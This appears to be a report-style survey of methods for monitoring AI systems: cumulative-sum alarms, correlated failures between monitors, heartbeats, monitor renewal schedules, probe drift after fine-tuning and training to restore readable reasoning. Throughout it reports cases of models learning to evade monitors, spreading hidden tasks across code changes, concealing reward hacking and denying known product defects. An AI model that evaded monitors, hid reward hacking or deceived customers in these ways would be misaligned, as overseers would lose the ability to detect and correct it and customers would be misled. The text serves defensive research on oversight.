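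Keeping the baseline fixed can matter more than adding up the readings. Suppose a process climbs by 0.02 standard deviations per reading, slowly enough for a moving baseline to absorb it. With a fixed baseline, the three-sigma rule would typically raise an alarm after roughly 60 readings and the cumulative sum after roughly 35. But a fixed baseline only suits a system whose normal behaviour stays the same. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated AI agents that learned from one another, and a monitor with a fixed baseline repeatedly flagged their ordinary learning.

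Scores must also still rise when outputs are harmful. When the shift is smaller than k, the total tends to fall, and only chance can push it over the threshold. With the settings above, a shift of 0.1 takes about 260 readings to detect. If training has taught a model to make harmful outputs score slightly lower than harmless ones, adding up the scores delays the alarm further. A shift of −0.25 would take about 19,000 readings to detect, far longer than the usual wait for a false alarm. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that studies of cumulative sums with the wrong settings usually assume that the total drifts upwards after a change. That assumption may be false under pressure. In one of Zhou and Tao's training experiments, the run with the most hacking had the lowest average score.

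### Harm split across requests

Cumulative evidence helps when someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. *SafeDream* (2026) describes a monitor that scores the risk of each turn in a conversation, subtracts the average score for harmless conversations and adds up what remains. Because the monitor subtracts only the average, the total has no tendency to fall during a harmless conversation. If the scores behaved like the readings in the table and the threshold was again 8, a false alarm would come after about 84 turns on average, rather than 737. A larger allowance would make false alarms rarer, but the monitor would miss weaker attacks.

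A language model can also weigh the evidence by reading the whole conversation. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that read one message at a time detected 78% of divided tasks, while one that read everything so far detected 96%, both with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. But the monitor that read everything so far raised its alarm too early more often. Its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task in 17% of cases, compared with 33% for the single-message monitor.

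Giving a monitor more of an agent's history doesn't always improve detection. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues on an agent that spread a hidden task over many separate code changes. Monitors that only saw more of the history missed the task, but one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

### Two monitors with shared misses

A second monitor can catch harm that the first one misses, just as a malaria test that detects a different protein can catch infections that another test misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1%. But some misses may have a common cause, such as a kind of harm that neither monitor's designer thought of. If a fifth of each monitor's misses have a common cause, both monitors miss the same 2% of cases for that reason. Their remaining misses are unrelated and overlap in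 another 8% × 8%, or 0.64%, so both miss about 2.6% in total.

The table shows how the share of misses with a common cause affects the result. In the last column, the common cause affects all three monitors.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by both of two monitors | Missed by all of three monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

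Cutting the share from 20% to 10% helps slightly more than adding a third monitor. No number of monitors with the same weakness can bring the missed share below 2%.

If an alarm from either monitor triggers action, false alarms also add up. Two monitors with a false-alarm rate of 1% each have a combined rate of about 2% if their false alarms are unrelated. The pair should therefore be compared with a single monitor whose threshold is low enough to give 2% false alarms. That monitor would miss about 6% of harmful cases if its scores for harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width. Adding a second monitor is better than lowering the threshold as long as less than about 58% of the misses have a common cause.

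In the example with 2.6% of cases missed, three-quarters of the harm that gets past both monitors does so for the shared reason, and selection would raise that proportion over time.

### How engineers estimate common causes

Safety engineers call the common-cause share the beta factor, and the IEC 61508 standard provides a checklist for estimating it. Engineers award points for things like physical separation, different technologies, staff training and protection from heat or vibration. For sensors, the total score corresponds to a beta between 1% and 10%. Engineers can also estimate beta from maintenance records by counting how often a single event disabled two devices.

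The checklist was designed for equipment, so its range may be too optimistic for AI monitors. Two judges that run on separate servers with separate power supplies may still have been trained on much the same text. The judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments evidently shared weaknesses.

Developers can measure the overlap directly by giving both monitors the same known positives. If each misses 30 out of 300, both would miss about three of the same cases if their misses were unrelated, and about eight if beta were 20%. Unrelated misses would be unlikely to coincide eight times. But this estimate covers only the kinds of harm in the test, and pressure may later increase the overlap.

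### Making silence an alarm

A broken smoke detector is as quiet as a working one in a house without a fire. Some systems avoid this ambiguity by requiring a continuous signal that all is well.

Railway track circuits are the classic example. A current runs through the rails of a section of track and holds a relay in the "clear" position. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current from the relay, which releases and turns the signal red. A flat battery, a cut wire or, usually, a broken rail also turns the signal red by cutting off the current. Most failures therefore stop trains instead of endangering them.

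This design cannot detect a fault that produces the same signal as safe conditions. Rust or crushed leaves can prevent a train's wheels from making good electrical contact with the rails, so the current still reaches the relay. On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit a stationary train from behind, killing nine people. Investigators found that faulty electronics in the track circuit had produced a signal like that of an empty track, so the control system did not detect the stationary train.

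Computer systems use heartbeats for a similar purpose. One program sends a short message at regular intervals, and another raises an alarm if the messages stop. This would quickly reveal a crashed monitor or a broken connection. A basic heartbeat might also have revealed that the Titan's acoustic sensors were sending no data, which could be mistaken for a quiet hull.

Heartbeats can cause false alarms too. If a monitor sends one every minute and the network loses one in a thousand, an alarm for every missing message would sound about 1.4 times a day. Waiting for three missing messages in a row would nearly eliminate these false alarms if the losses were unrelated, but detecting a real failure would then take about three minutes. Network faults tend to come in bursts, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

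A monitor can keep sending heartbeats after it has lost the ability to detect harm. The probe in Zhou and Tao's experiment produced a score at every step, but the score was always close to zero. A heartbeat would be more informative if the monitor had to flag a known positive each time, which would make the heartbeat a frequent proof test. The known positives need to vary, or the monitor may still flag them after it has stopped detecting anything else.

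Someone also has to decide what happens when the heartbeat stops. Stopping is usually safe for a train but not for an aircraft in flight. An AI developer could suspend a model's access to tools until its monitor is working again, but if the monitor failed often, staff would have a reason to override the rule.

### How often to renew a monitor

A gradual decline in detection may not interrupt a heartbeat at all. If the decline is predictable, developers can replace or retrain the monitor on a schedule. Suppose its detection rate halves every H days and each renewal restores the initial rate. With T days between renewals, the average share of the initial rate is

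(1 − 2^(−T/H)) / (0.693 × T/H).

The table uses a half-life of 30 days.

| Days between renewals | Average share of initial rate | Share just before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 79% |
| 30 | 72% | 50% |
| 60 | 54% | 25% |
| 90 | 42% | 13% |

A monitor that starts with a 90% detection rate would catch 65% of harmful cases on average if renewed every 30 days, and 80% if renewed every 10 days. These averages are too optimistic if an attacker knows the schedule, so it is safer to plan around the last column or make the renewal dates unpredictable.

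The half-life has to be estimated from tests. If a monitor catches 90% of known positives when new and 64% after 15 days, its half-life is about 30 days. But if the second test used only 100 cases, the half-life could be roughly 21 to 51 days because of chance alone.

The calculation also assumes that each renewal removes the cause of the decline. Retraining a monitor on recent cases does little about harm that nobody has found, because the undiscovered cases have no labels. Replacing it with a different kind of monitor may work better, but there are only so many different kinds. A developer with 12 sufficiently different monitors would run out in a year if it replaced them monthly, or in four months if it replaced them every 10 days.

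### Probes after routine updates

A fixed schedule can miss a sudden decline caused by a change to the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how activation probes perform when developers update the model but not the probe. The tests used two open models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests the model should refuse. Combining these with different layers, updates and training samples gave 2,520 cases.

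Some updates quantised the model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Others fine-tuned it, training it further on a narrower set of examples. The probes lost at least 0.05 AUC in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method, but in less than 4% after any kind of quantisation. Nearly 14% of the fine-tuned cases ended with an AUC below 0.70, while none of the 840 quantised cases did.

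The type of probe also mattered, with large losses in 57% of cases for personal information and 8% for refusal. Even small losses of AUC could matter when false alarms had to be rare. Probes for high-stakes situations lost a median of only 0.014 AUC, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, their detection rate fell by a median of about 12 percentage points. Many of the 2,520 cases differed only in the sample used to train the probe, so they provide less evidence than 2,520 independent cases would.

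Most of the information was still in the updated models, but encoded differently. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Another repair needed no labelled examples. It involved running the same ordinary texts through the old and new models, then using the paired activations to learn a mapping from the new model's activations to the old model's form. The original probe could then be used on the mapped activations.

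In a separate set of 216 tests, 111 cases needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained at least half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70. That is a generous standard, and typical results were better. The best repairs brought the personal-information probes to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

These routine updates didn't put the probes under pressure, because nothing in the fine-tuning rewarded the models for lowering a probe's score. Under pressure, a similar repair might reverse some of the representation drift that Wong and colleagues observed, but it could not help with harmful text that the original probe had always misread. Ordinary texts might also not reveal a change that affects only harmful ones. Duan's results support rechecking probes after every fine-tuning run, but they don't show that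 realignment can restore a probe after a model has been trained against it.

### Restoring a model's readable reasoning

Repairing the monitor may not be enough if the model's reasoning has become uninformative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the reasoning itself with a separate stage of training. This stage rewarded conditional mutual information, which is how much information the reasoning carries about the output beyond what the prompt already gives.

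To estimate it, they had the model make several attempts at the same prompt. They then compared how likely each output was after its own reasoning with its average likelihood after the reasoning from all the attempts. Suppose there are two attempts, and an output has an 80% chance of appearing after its own reasoning and a 20% chance after the other attempt's reasoning. The average is 50%, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, before adjusting for the output's length. If the output is equally likely after either, its own reasoning predicts it no better than the other attempt's does, and the reward is zero.

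The training focused on the least informative reasoning, so the model could not score well just by improving reasoning that was already clear. A second term limited how much the output following a given piece of reasoning could change, because the model might otherwise raise its reward by turning its reasoning into a private code. The reward did not include any monitor's verdict, so the training did not teach the model what a particular monitor would miss.

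Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative. The first had learned to reason briefly. On science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as rated by a model judge, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On mathematics problems, it recovered only 24%.

The second was a coding model that had learned to hide its reward hacking when it was trained against a monitor. The table shows the results, with the fourth column calculated from the averages in the second and third.

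| | Attempts that were hacks | Hacks caught | Undetected hacks, share of all attempts | False-alarm rate | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86% | 1% | 85% | 3% | 11% |
| With the limit on changes | 27% | 37% | 17% | 4% | 49% |
| Without the limit | 11% | 55% | 5% | 20% | 21% |

The version without the limit produced the fewest undetected hacks, but it flagged a fifth of harmless attempts and seldom solved the problem. With the limit, the model was much more useful, though the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. Most of the increase in correct programs came from the model writing reasoning that it could already turn into correct code. The repair therefore worked largely by changing what the model did, and only partly by making it reveal its hacks.

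The third model answered customers' questions about products. Its training had included documents about hiding defects and about a monitor that read its reasoning. It had learned to conceal its intentions without any direct penalty. The repair reduced explicit denials of known defects from 56% to 25% of cases and raised the monitor's detection rate for those denials from 40% to 93%.

The method also helped when nobody had deliberately degraded a model's reasoning. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors and probes became better at predicting whether a model's answer would be safe. This result is more encouraging than that of MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, who had found that rewarding a model for being easy to monitor did not reliably work. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a monitor's right-or-wrong verdict may give the model too little information about how to change its reasoning.

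They did not test whether the improvement survives further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor. If a developer resumes the training that rewarded hidden hacking, the repaired model will face the same incentive. It would make sense to apply the repair after the last round of such training and then check the result against actual behaviour, for example with hidden tests.
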